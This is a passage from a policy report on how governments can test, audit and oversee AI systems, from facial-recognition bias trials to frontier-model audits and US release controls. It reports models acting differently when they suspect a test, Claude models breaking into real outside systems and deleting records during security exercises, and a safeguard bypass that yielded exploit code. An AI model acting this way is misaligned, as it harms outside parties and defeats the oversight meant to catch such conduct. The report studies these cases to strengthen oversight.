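A stricter threshold reduces false alerts but misses more wanted people. At a threshold of 0.60, recognition rose from 85 to 89 per cent after the testers relaxed the settings for detecting faces in the London video, and Mansfield used 89 per cent as the headline figure. The testers tried these settings on the same video they used for the final score, so the figure may be slightly too high. For a watch list of 10,000, Mansfield expected about one false alert for every 6,000 people who walked past. With shorter lists, an earlier version of the software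 had recognised about 72 per cent and given about one false alert per 1,000 people.

Street conditions affected recognition rates as much as who was walking past. The software recognised 91 per cent of volunteers when the street was fairly clear and 85 per cent when it was crowded. On the busiest day it recognised only 77 per cent of those shorter than 170 centimetres, probably because taller people blocked the camera's view. It recognised only 84 per cent of volunteers under 21, partly because most of them were cadets who came that day.

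Differences between ethnic groups depended on the threshold. At 0.56, two-thirds of the volunteers whom the software falsely matched were Black, although Black volunteers made only 29 per cent of the walks, and chance was very unlikely to explain the difference. At 0.60 and above, there were too few false alerts to show a statistically significant difference, meaning one that chance would produce less than 5 per cent of the time. Mansfield judged the system equitable at those thresholds and advised police to use 0.60 or higher. Big Brother Watch (2023), a privacy campaign group, held that the same results confirmed significant race and sex biases, which police could reduce but not eliminate by choosing the right settings.

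Mansfield's standard counts a system as equitable if a difference between groups is not statistically significant. This is a weakness because small tests rarely produce significant differences, so a system is more likely to pass if fewer people take part. The software recognised Black women 83 per cent of the time and everyone else 90 per cent. The probability of a gap that large arising by chance was 5.1 per cent, just over the 5 per cent limit, so the gap did not count as evidence of unfairness.

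The result at 0.64 is also weaker than it looks. The testers observed no false alerts, which Mansfield described as a rate of "identically 0.0" for every group, but the true rate could be above zero. If the 4,000 walks had been independent, the 3/n bound for a watch list of 10,000 would be about one false alert in 24,000 passes. But they were not independent, and at 0.62 both false alerts came from the same person. If each volunteer's ten walks count as one trial, the bound is about one in 2,400, or about one in 360 for the 60 Black women alone. British police guidance suggests a rate below one in 1,000, and this test cannot show that the software meets it for Black women.

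The test conditions were also easier for the software than those in police work would be. The weather was sunny, the volunteers' photographs were at most a day or so old, and the testers had asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones.

### What later tests found

The laboratory kept the images and video and has used them to test other products. That makes the products easy to compare, but any peculiarity of those 400 people affects every result.

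The worst figures came from the software that searches still photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) records that, at a threshold of 0.8, the software returned a false match in 9.9 per cent of searches for Black women who were not in the database and 0.04 per cent of searches for White people who were not in it. Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated false matches, but the software then found 98 per cent of the Asian people who were in the database, 91 per cent of the White people and 87 per cent of the Black people. The UK government reported that the police were confident their training and procedures protected the public, and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The laboratory's tests cannot show whether that confidence is justified, because they did not include the officers who review matches.

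Essex Police used different software, from the company Corsight, and commissioned two studies of it. The laboratory found that, at a threshold of 55 on Corsight's own scale, the software recognised 89 per cent of the volunteers. Cambridge University found that, at the same threshold, it recognised just over half of the people on the watch list, according to Biometric Update. Differences in cameras, crowds or software versions could explain the gap, but a buyer who saw only one study would have badly misjudged the uncertainty.

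The Cambridge researchers also found that the system was significantly more likely to recognise Black people than others. In the laboratory's test, it recognised 94 per cent of Black men and 86 per cent of White men, but the difference was not significant. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reported that the force had paused its deployments, which it later resumed. Essex Police (2026) wrote that neither study had found that the software disproportionately identified people falsely. That is a fair reading at thresholds of 55 and above. At 50 and below, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) found significant differences, and Black women had the most false alerts. The evidence is thin even at 55, because the laboratory counted only seven false alerts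 from three people, and its percentages imply that one Black woman caused five of them.

Results from real use can fill some of these gaps. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police's cameras falsely alerted on 10 people, eight of them Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Big Brother Watch (2025) put the number of people scanned at over 3 million, or about one false alert per 300,000 people. This rate is so far below the laboratory's estimate for a threshold of 0.60 that the force was probably using a stricter threshold. But even if 40 per cent of the people scanned had been Black, eight or more of the ten would be Black by chance only about one time in 80. The software may be at fault, or the watch lists may have contained more Black people, giving Black passers-by more faces to be mistaken for. Either way, the disparity seems to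 have persisted at a setting where the laboratory's test produced too few false alerts to detect a disparity.

### When a model suspects a test

A language model, unlike a camera system, might behave better because someone is testing it. The network warns that a model's behaviour may change when something in the input suggests a test, and that real work is unlikely to contain such clues.

When a model often suspects that it is being tested, its good behaviour is much weaker evidence of how it will behave in use, although the suspicion may not have changed its behaviour. Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 tests but mentions in 960 of them that it might be in a test. The 3/n rule puts the upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour at 0.3 per cent if the ministry counts all 1,000 tests, but at 7.5 per cent if it counts only the 40 in which the model did not mention the possibility. Even those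 40 are doubtful, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

It would help to know how often the model has the same suspicion during ordinary work. If it nearly always does, its behaviour in tests may be a reasonable guide. If it rarely does, the tests are unrepresentative in the same way as a test without phone transcripts, and running more of them would not fix that. Testers can also remove clues that suggest a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

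### When the system in use differs from the one tested

Critics cited by Computer Weekly said that Essex Police originally relied on tests of entirely different algorithms, used by other forces, to assess whether facial recognition might discriminate. This mistake is easier to make with a language model, because two systems can share a name and version number and still behave differently. The network warns that the same model may have materially different abilities depending on which company runs it. A company may store the model's numbers less precisely to save money, limit how much text the model can read at once, or make a mistake in the software that runs it.

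The equipment around a system can change too. During the 2022 police test, the cameras in Cardiff failed in the heat and the team replaced them with a single camera. Although the software was the same, recognition fell significantly until the testers adjusted the settings for smaller, less frontal faces.

The ministry should therefore rerun a fixed set of reports after installation and after every update. Comparing overall scores would be a weak check, because with 100 urgent reports, a rise in the miss rate from 1 to 3 per cent would mean only about two more misses, which could easily be chance. Comparing the answers report by report is more sensitive. A language model's answers vary slightly between runs, so the ministry would first need to measure that variation. If far more reports than usual then changed piles, it would know that something was different.

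### When a test does damage

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covered four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In one case, a model downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records.

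The incidents also revealed gaps in Anthropic's evidence about its models. Its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. They had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that could not be solved using only the permitted targets. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a batch that contained the fourth incident.

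In July, Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation, as they had written in their reasoning. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on this reasoning, which it now considered biased towards continuing the task. When Anthropic recreated the most serious case in a simulation, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so the experiment can't show what they would do if they thought it was real.

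Cutting off the internet makes such tests safer but less like real use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which UK AISI deliberately gave a model internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online. The interior ministry's model can only sort text, so testing it is unlikely to harm outsiders in this way. But in a field trial, the model could put a real warning in the routine pile, where officers might miss it. To avoid this, officers could keep sorting every report themselves while the model runs alongside. The ministry would then learn how often the model and the officers disagree, but not how carefully officers would check the routine pile once they trusted the model.

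### What testers recommend reporting

A score without these details is hard to interpret, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* treats good reporting as a condition for informed decisions and meaningful oversight. The network's July 2026 guide is more specific. It asks evaluators to record or report:

- what they wanted to measure, why these tasks measure it and what the tasks leave out;
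- the exact model version, the company that ran it, the version of the test code and all the settings;
- whether the model's safeguards were on, and any attempts to get round them;
- which prompts and settings they tried and rejected, and how they kept the final test cases separate;
- how many times they ran each task, how they combined the scores and how uncertain the result is;
- how often automatic graders agreed with human ones on a sample;
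- any sign that the model suspected a test, and how this might affect the result.

Evaluators should also keep full logs and read some of them, especially those from failed or odd runs, because an average score may not show that a model misunderstood the question or cheated.

Mansfield's 2023 report documents software versions, settings and thresholds well, but gives its headline rates without a margin of error. The laboratory's 2026 report on Corsight is better in this respect. It gives the false alert rate for Black women as 0.83 per cent, with a standard error of 0.83 per cent, so readers can see that the estimate is almost useless.

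The guide covers only automated tests, mainly of capability. It leaves out adversarial testing, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results, so it would be little help to the ministry in deciding whether its sabotage tests were good enough. The network also leaves open which of these steps an evaluator with little money should prioritize.

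## Independent examiners: what they see and how far their findings can be trusted

The interior ministry's own tests cannot replace the developer's internal records, so the ministry has to decide how far to trust an examiner who has seen those records.

Suppose the ministry thinks there is a one in five chance that the developer's account of the model hides a serious flaw, and an examiner then reports no flaw. If there were a flaw, the examiner would report it only if they had the access needed to find it (probability a), recognised it (probability s), and were willing and free to report it (probability r). The chance of a clean report despite a flaw is therefore 1 − asr. If the examiner never reports a flaw that doesn't exist, the chance of a flaw after a clean report is 0.2(1 − asr) ÷ (0.2(1 − asr) + 0.8).

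An examiner who scores 0.9 on each of access, skill and candour cuts the chance from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent. If access falls to 0.2, even perfect skill and candour cut it only to about 17 per cent. The product asr cannot exceed its smallest factor, so a skilled and honest examiner cannot make up for records the developer withheld.

### Four levels of assurance

Buyers cannot measure these probabilities, but they can ask what the examiner saw and for how long. Brundage and colleagues built their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) around such questions. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

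| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
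| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial view of the models' internals; samples of training and test logs; safety cases; records of decisions; staff interviews | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full view of all models; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs; serious misstatements | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
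| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several separate teams; checks on hardware; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

An assurance level describes how confident the auditor is in the findings, not how safe the developer is. An auditor working at AAL-3 could conclude with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are terrible, so a buyer who treated the level as a safety grade could be badly misled.

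At AAL-1, auditors take most of what the developer tells them at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, for example by rerunning some of the developer's tests, but they still assume that the company is not deliberately deceiving them. Auditors drop that assumption only at the top two levels, and AAL-4 is the "treaty-grade" level that rival states might one day need. AAL-2 would probably be enough if the ministry is mainly worried about a careless developer, but not if it fears that a foreign government has told the developer to hide something, because auditors at that level assume no such deception.

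An audit can also be right about everything the auditor examined and still mislead. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and give several examples. An auditor may examine a company's flagship product and never see a riskier model that only its staff use. A company may guard its public service well but leave the model's files easy to steal, and a thief could then run the model without any safeguards. Developers also sometimes give government customers versions with different safeguards, which the auditor may not have examined.

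### How the forecasts have held up

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by early to mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. With much less confidence, they suggested early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, but only if large investments began soon.

The forecast for AAL-1 was safe, because the forecasters counted a 2025 review as one of the first such audits. In that review METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined a risk report by Anthropic. The company gave METR internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR has been wary of the word "audit". In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it explained that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful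 oversight.

AAL-2 has been only partly achieved. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed the risks from AI agents the companies use internally. Covering four developers at once was new, but the assessment window was one month, whereas AAL-2 takes several. For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked in October from a single internal document, which is less access than even AAL-1 requires.

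The nearest thing to AAL-2 came in November, with METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR had the private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. Brundage and colleagues had hoped for such access by mid-2026, so it came a few months late and at one developer. They also wanted AAL-2 auditors to be accredited, and in January they were still calling for someone to set up an accreditation scheme.

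### Examiners inside the developers

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise long before release, while only the developer's own staff are using the model. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every use. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it. An examiner who works in the developer's offices for months is much more likely to see the first two kinds of problem, and can look for the third by examining how the developer trains the model.

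In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. On 15 October the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work on those terms, and compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but it cannot veto what the team publishes, a point Boero (2026) also stressed in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Its other evaluators, including the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

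OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control. It will examine whether training encourages this behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

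The terms differ most in what the developer can do to the findings.

| Work | What the examiner sees | What the developer can do to the findings |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report | The internal version of the report | Veto publication or redact any part (Anthropic did neither) |
| METR's November 2026 review of the same report | The internal version and extensive other non-public data | Redact non-public information, though METR can disclose that this happened and whether its findings depended on what was cut |
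| METR's team inside Anthropic | Roughly what an employee sees | Require narrow redactions, with no veto |
| OpenAI's four assessors | What each assessor's agreed scope covers | Redact confidential information and request delays |

A developer's veto over publication does the most damage to a reader's confidence. Suppose examiners review ten models and find four dangerous, and the developers block those four reviews. The ministry would read six clean reviews and might conclude that frontier models are generally safe. Anthropic allowed METR's October review to be published, but readers cannot tell from a published review whether a developer has blocked another.

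Redaction is less harmful if the examiner can tell readers that something important is missing. METR had the right to do this in November, and OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Delay matters more than it seems to, because if a developer held back a warning for 60 days, the ministry might sign the contract in the meantime.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, gives an example of what outsiders can miss. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version that METR read, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly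 two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was defensible, but a government that read only this would probably have thought the company was further from doubling its speed than it was, and only someone with access to both versions could have pointed that out.

OpenAI's pilot has drawn criticism for its narrow scope. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary action, but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, since Apollo itself describes "scoped rules of access". Six weeks on one well-chosen question could still answer that question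 soundly, but OpenAI's customers should not read the result as a general statement about the company's safety.

These terms also make AAL-3 look unlikely by early 2027. An AAL-3 auditor stays for years, can examine anything and takes no money from the company. METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest, but it began only in October and Anthropic granted it voluntarily.

### What METR found in October

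Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed its section on misalignment, which means that a model pursues ends its developers did not intend. Anthropic built this section much like an assurance case, around eight main claims. Among other things, it claimed that:

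- the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly;
- the misalignment it already knows about would do little harm;
- severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely;
- if a model did try to cause a catastrophe, safeguards would probably reduce the harm.

Anthropic also listed ways it could be wrong. For example, models might recognise tests more often than it believed, or their abilities might jump as it trained larger ones.

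Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause it, and they put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This makes their agreement fragile, because developers are working hard to make models more capable. The review appeared three months after the date it covered. By then, a more capable model could have overturned its conclusion even if Anthropic's safeguards had not changed.

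They also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A finding of low risk is weak evidence, even if correct, when the method would probably have returned it anyway. Suppose a method returns "low" 95 per cent of the time when the risk is low and 80 per cent of the time when it is high. A "low" result should then reduce a 20 per cent suspicion of high risk only to about 17 per cent.

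Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Access to one internal document was therefore enough, even in a light review, to make the assessment less favorable. But the reviewers had only that document, so they could judge Anthropic's argument but could not look for bad results that Anthropic had left out of it.

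METR (2026) had reached a similar split verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic's evidence included a survey on how people used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also knew from its own research that people answer such surveys unreliably. An examiner with full access but little experience could easily overlook that kind of flaw.

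METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A lack of such reports could not count as evidence for Model 2, because the public had no access to it.

Access helped again in November, when METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research had been low in July. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

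METR agreed in all three reviews that the risk was low, but that summary leaves out most of what METR found. The ministry should ask separately whether an examiner agrees with a claim and whether the developer's evidence supports it, because the examiner's agreement may depend on something that will soon change. The reviews also concern catastrophes. They are relevant to the ministry's sub-claim that the model would not deliberately misfile reports, but they do not measure how many warnings it would miss by accident.

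### Who pays, and who can end the access

Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor's fee should never depend on the result, but they don't think this is enough, because an auditor may still fear losing the next contract if its report is harsh. They cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose accounts turned out to be fraudulent, as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

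In other fields, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees counts as a threat to the auditor's independence. Frontier AI has too few developers for that rule to work easily. If an auditor's only clients were six frontier developers paying equal fees, each would provide about 17 per cent of the total. The auditor would have to find other work, accept a looser limit or get its money from somewhere else, such as a common fund. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors.

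Donations are one alternative to fees from developers. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, roughly 70 times the lowest cost estimate for an AAL-2 audit. An organisation with that much money has less need of those fees, but a government that relies on its findings should still ask who the donors are.

METR needs access that only the developers can grant. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can take away any power it has. On this view, bank examiners are a poor comparison because the law gives them their authority. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated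 people at a company would normally have to step aside from auditing it.

Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic gave up the veto in its published terms. METR also published harsh findings in May and October, which counts against the idea that it avoids offending Anthropic. But it agreed with the company's conclusion on catastrophic risk every time, perhaps because the risk was low. A harder test of its independence will come when it thinks a model is too dangerous and the developer disagrees, and nobody can say yet whether METR would keep its access then.

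Staff who move between examiners and developers create a similar problem. An examiner who hopes to work for a developer soon has a reason to be lenient, and one who recently worked there may be judging their own work or that of friends. Other professions require a cooling-off period between the two jobs, and OpenAI's protocols for its assessors cover such periods and the disclosure of conflicts of interest.

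Strict conflict-of-interest rules would shrink a very small pool of experts, many of whom own shares in frontier companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the lead auditor holds no direct stake in the company, while recent employees can work on narrow technical questions if they disclose any shares. This would keep people who know where to look for problems. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that it could also let a lead auditor without a conflict sign off on work done by a subcontractor who has one.

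Past cooperation raises the same doubts. Apollo has already worked with OpenAI to test methods for stopping models from scheming. It therefore knows things a newcomer would take months to learn, but it may also find it harder to conclude that those methods fail. The AAL proposal has 48 authors, several of whom work at METR, Apollo or Transluce, which stand to gain if governments demand audits.

Deep access also makes an examiner a target for attackers. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole a key it used to access public models, and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. A developer can reasonably insist that examiners work on its premises and use its equipment, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, but it could then observe what they look at. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that protect the developer's secrets and prevent the developer from watching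 or influencing the tests.

### Who checks the examiners

The interior ministry might hire a private firm to check the domestic supplier's work, and would then need a way to tell a good firm from a bad one. In September 2025 the UK government published a roadmap to try to solve this problem for the British market. The government counted more than 524 companies selling AI assurance, which together contributed about £1.01 billion in gross value added in 2024. It forecast that this would grow to more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to the use of AI. That would take growth of about 30 per cent a year for eleven years, so the forecast is better read as an ambition. Independent third-party firms make up a fairly small part of this market.

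The Starmer government, which left office in 2026, chose to start with individual assessors. It planned to convene a consortium to draft a code of ethics and a skills framework, as groundwork for certifying them professionally. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, equal to about 1 per cent of the market's value in 2024. Starting with individuals makes sense while methods are changing quickly, because a competent assessor can learn a new method after a certificate for the old one goes out of date. But the ministry would learn from an assessor's certificate only that the assessor was skilled. Certification would not force a foreign developer to open its records, and assessors would still depend on whoever paid them.

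Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation specifically for auditors of frontier AI, with a basic tier and specialist endorsements in areas such as biosecurity. Organisations could earn accreditation if they had enough qualified staff and good quality control. People without accreditation could still do technical work under supervision, which would let academics take part.

They also want an "auditor of auditors". Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron's collapse to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. An AI version would be a nonprofit whose standards need government approval. It would inspect audits, withdraw accreditation from bad auditors, and fine them or refer serious cases for enforcement. It could inspect an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and checking whether the two reach the same conclusion.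 If two competent auditors often disagreed, buyers would know not to rely heavily on either.

Such a body would also have weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues say that financial auditing has continued to struggle with conflicts of interest and box-ticking despite the American reforms. In AI, the inspectors would probably come from the same small group of experts as the auditors. Passing laws to create the body could also take years. In the meantime, a buyer could ask whether an examiner follows AEF-1, an early standard for AI evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum. Evaluators that follow it disclose their conflicts of interest, their access and any limits on what they can publish.

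Brundage and colleagues suggest that several governments could appoint and remove the oversight body's board members, and that many members should come from outside both AI and auditing, to prevent capture by one country or the industry. This could suit the interior ministry's government, which cannot audit a foreign frontier developer itself but could help choose the people who judge the auditors. The government's influence would depend on whether the developer's home country accepted the arrangement, because the board would have nothing to inspect if the developer refused the auditors access.

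## Turning findings into decisions: approval, purchase and withdrawal

In October, METR judged part of Anthropic's risk report far from adequate, but it could not make anyone act on that judgement. Examiners can only report what they find, so their findings have consequences only if someone else has the power to refuse to buy a model, block its sale or switch it off.

### Five levers

| Lever | Who decides | On what evidence | How to challenge the decision |
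|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing conditions | The buyer | The supplier's assurance case and the buyer's own tests | A losing bidder can usually complain to a review body or court |
| Market approval | The developer, an outside examiner or a regulator, depending on the product | Evidence that the product meets published requirements | Appeal to the examiner or regulator, then to a court |
| Licensing | A government department | An application that describes the product, the recipient and the use | Appeal within the department, then to a court, though judges often defer on national security |
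| Liability | A court, after harm has occurred | Whatever documents and testimony the injured person can obtain | Appeal to a higher court |
| Order to withdraw | A regulator or minister | Signs of danger, often incomplete because the matter is urgent | A request to reconsider or a lawsuit, usually while the order stays in force |

Market approval lets a product go on general sale, while a licence lets a particular company do a particular thing, such as supply a foreign customer.

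Purchasing conditions are the only tool that the interior ministry fully controls, and they work only on suppliers that want its contract. A buyer can also use its purchasing power for reasons unrelated to any test. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on how customers could use its models (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that companies using those models could no longer do business with the department, and Anthropic sued.

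A liability claim requires someone who knows they were harmed and can show why. A person whom the ministry's model wrongly flagged may never learn that the report exists. The family of someone who died in an attack would know of the harm but would need secret reports to prove that the model had missed a warning. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets a court presume a defect if the maker refuses to disclose evidence. That would help in a claim against the developer, but the reports belong to the ministry.

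### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the order, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a review process with four steps:

1. Agencies including the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, develop a classified benchmark of how capable AI models are in cyber operations.
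2. The NSA's director consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

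The order then states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. This does not stop officials from requiring a licence under another law, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer only three days. The order also sets no consequence for a bad result. If the NSA's testers found a model alarming, they could tell the developer, but the order would give them no power to delay its release. A developer that disagreed with the classification could not rely on the order in court either, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

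According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the review could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so it does not measure how well a model would sort the interior ministry's reports.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities, and because they take no money from the developers, they avoid the conflict of interest that private auditors face.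 But they depend on contracts from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

### The unpublished framework

The White House met its 1 August deadline for the voluntary framework but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (Semafor, 2026) reports that officials briefed a handful of companies on 4 August and told them the framework would stay private. Other developers therefore had to decide whether to volunteer for a review without knowing its terms. Smaller and open-source companies were mostly in this position, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

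The objections came from both left and right. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than two dozen other groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, wrote to Trump asking for the framework's release. They argued that a process known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress could not write sensible laws without seeing the framework. They added that whoever reviews a model first may be able to restrict public access to it.

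Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that also signed the letter, had told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". The government's dealings with OpenAI in June support his claim. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that officials, while still designing the framework, asked the company to release its GPT-5.6 model only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term model but went along with it. Although officials had not issued an order, OpenAI could hardly have ignored that Anthropic had lost the use of its two best models less than two weeks earlier.

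The administration did not explain the secrecy to Semafor. One plausible reason is that developers could use a published benchmark to train their models to score below the threshold. The coalition accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts. But officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish who decides, how long a review takes and how a developer can object. The campaign group Protect Democracy requested the text and its legal basis in August and sued four federal bodies on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The framework was still unpublished nine days later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

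### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers from the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of the abilities the safeguards block.

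Amazon researchers then found a narrower way round the safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to the Treasury secretary, and the government acted within about a day, according to Rasser.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. It faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the letter. Anthropic wrote that officials had given it only spoken evidence of a possible bypass. The company could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both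 models off for everyone, including Americans, whose access the order did not restrict.

On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with 12 questions, including whether other models had the same ability, whether officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before issuing the order, and who could decide to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

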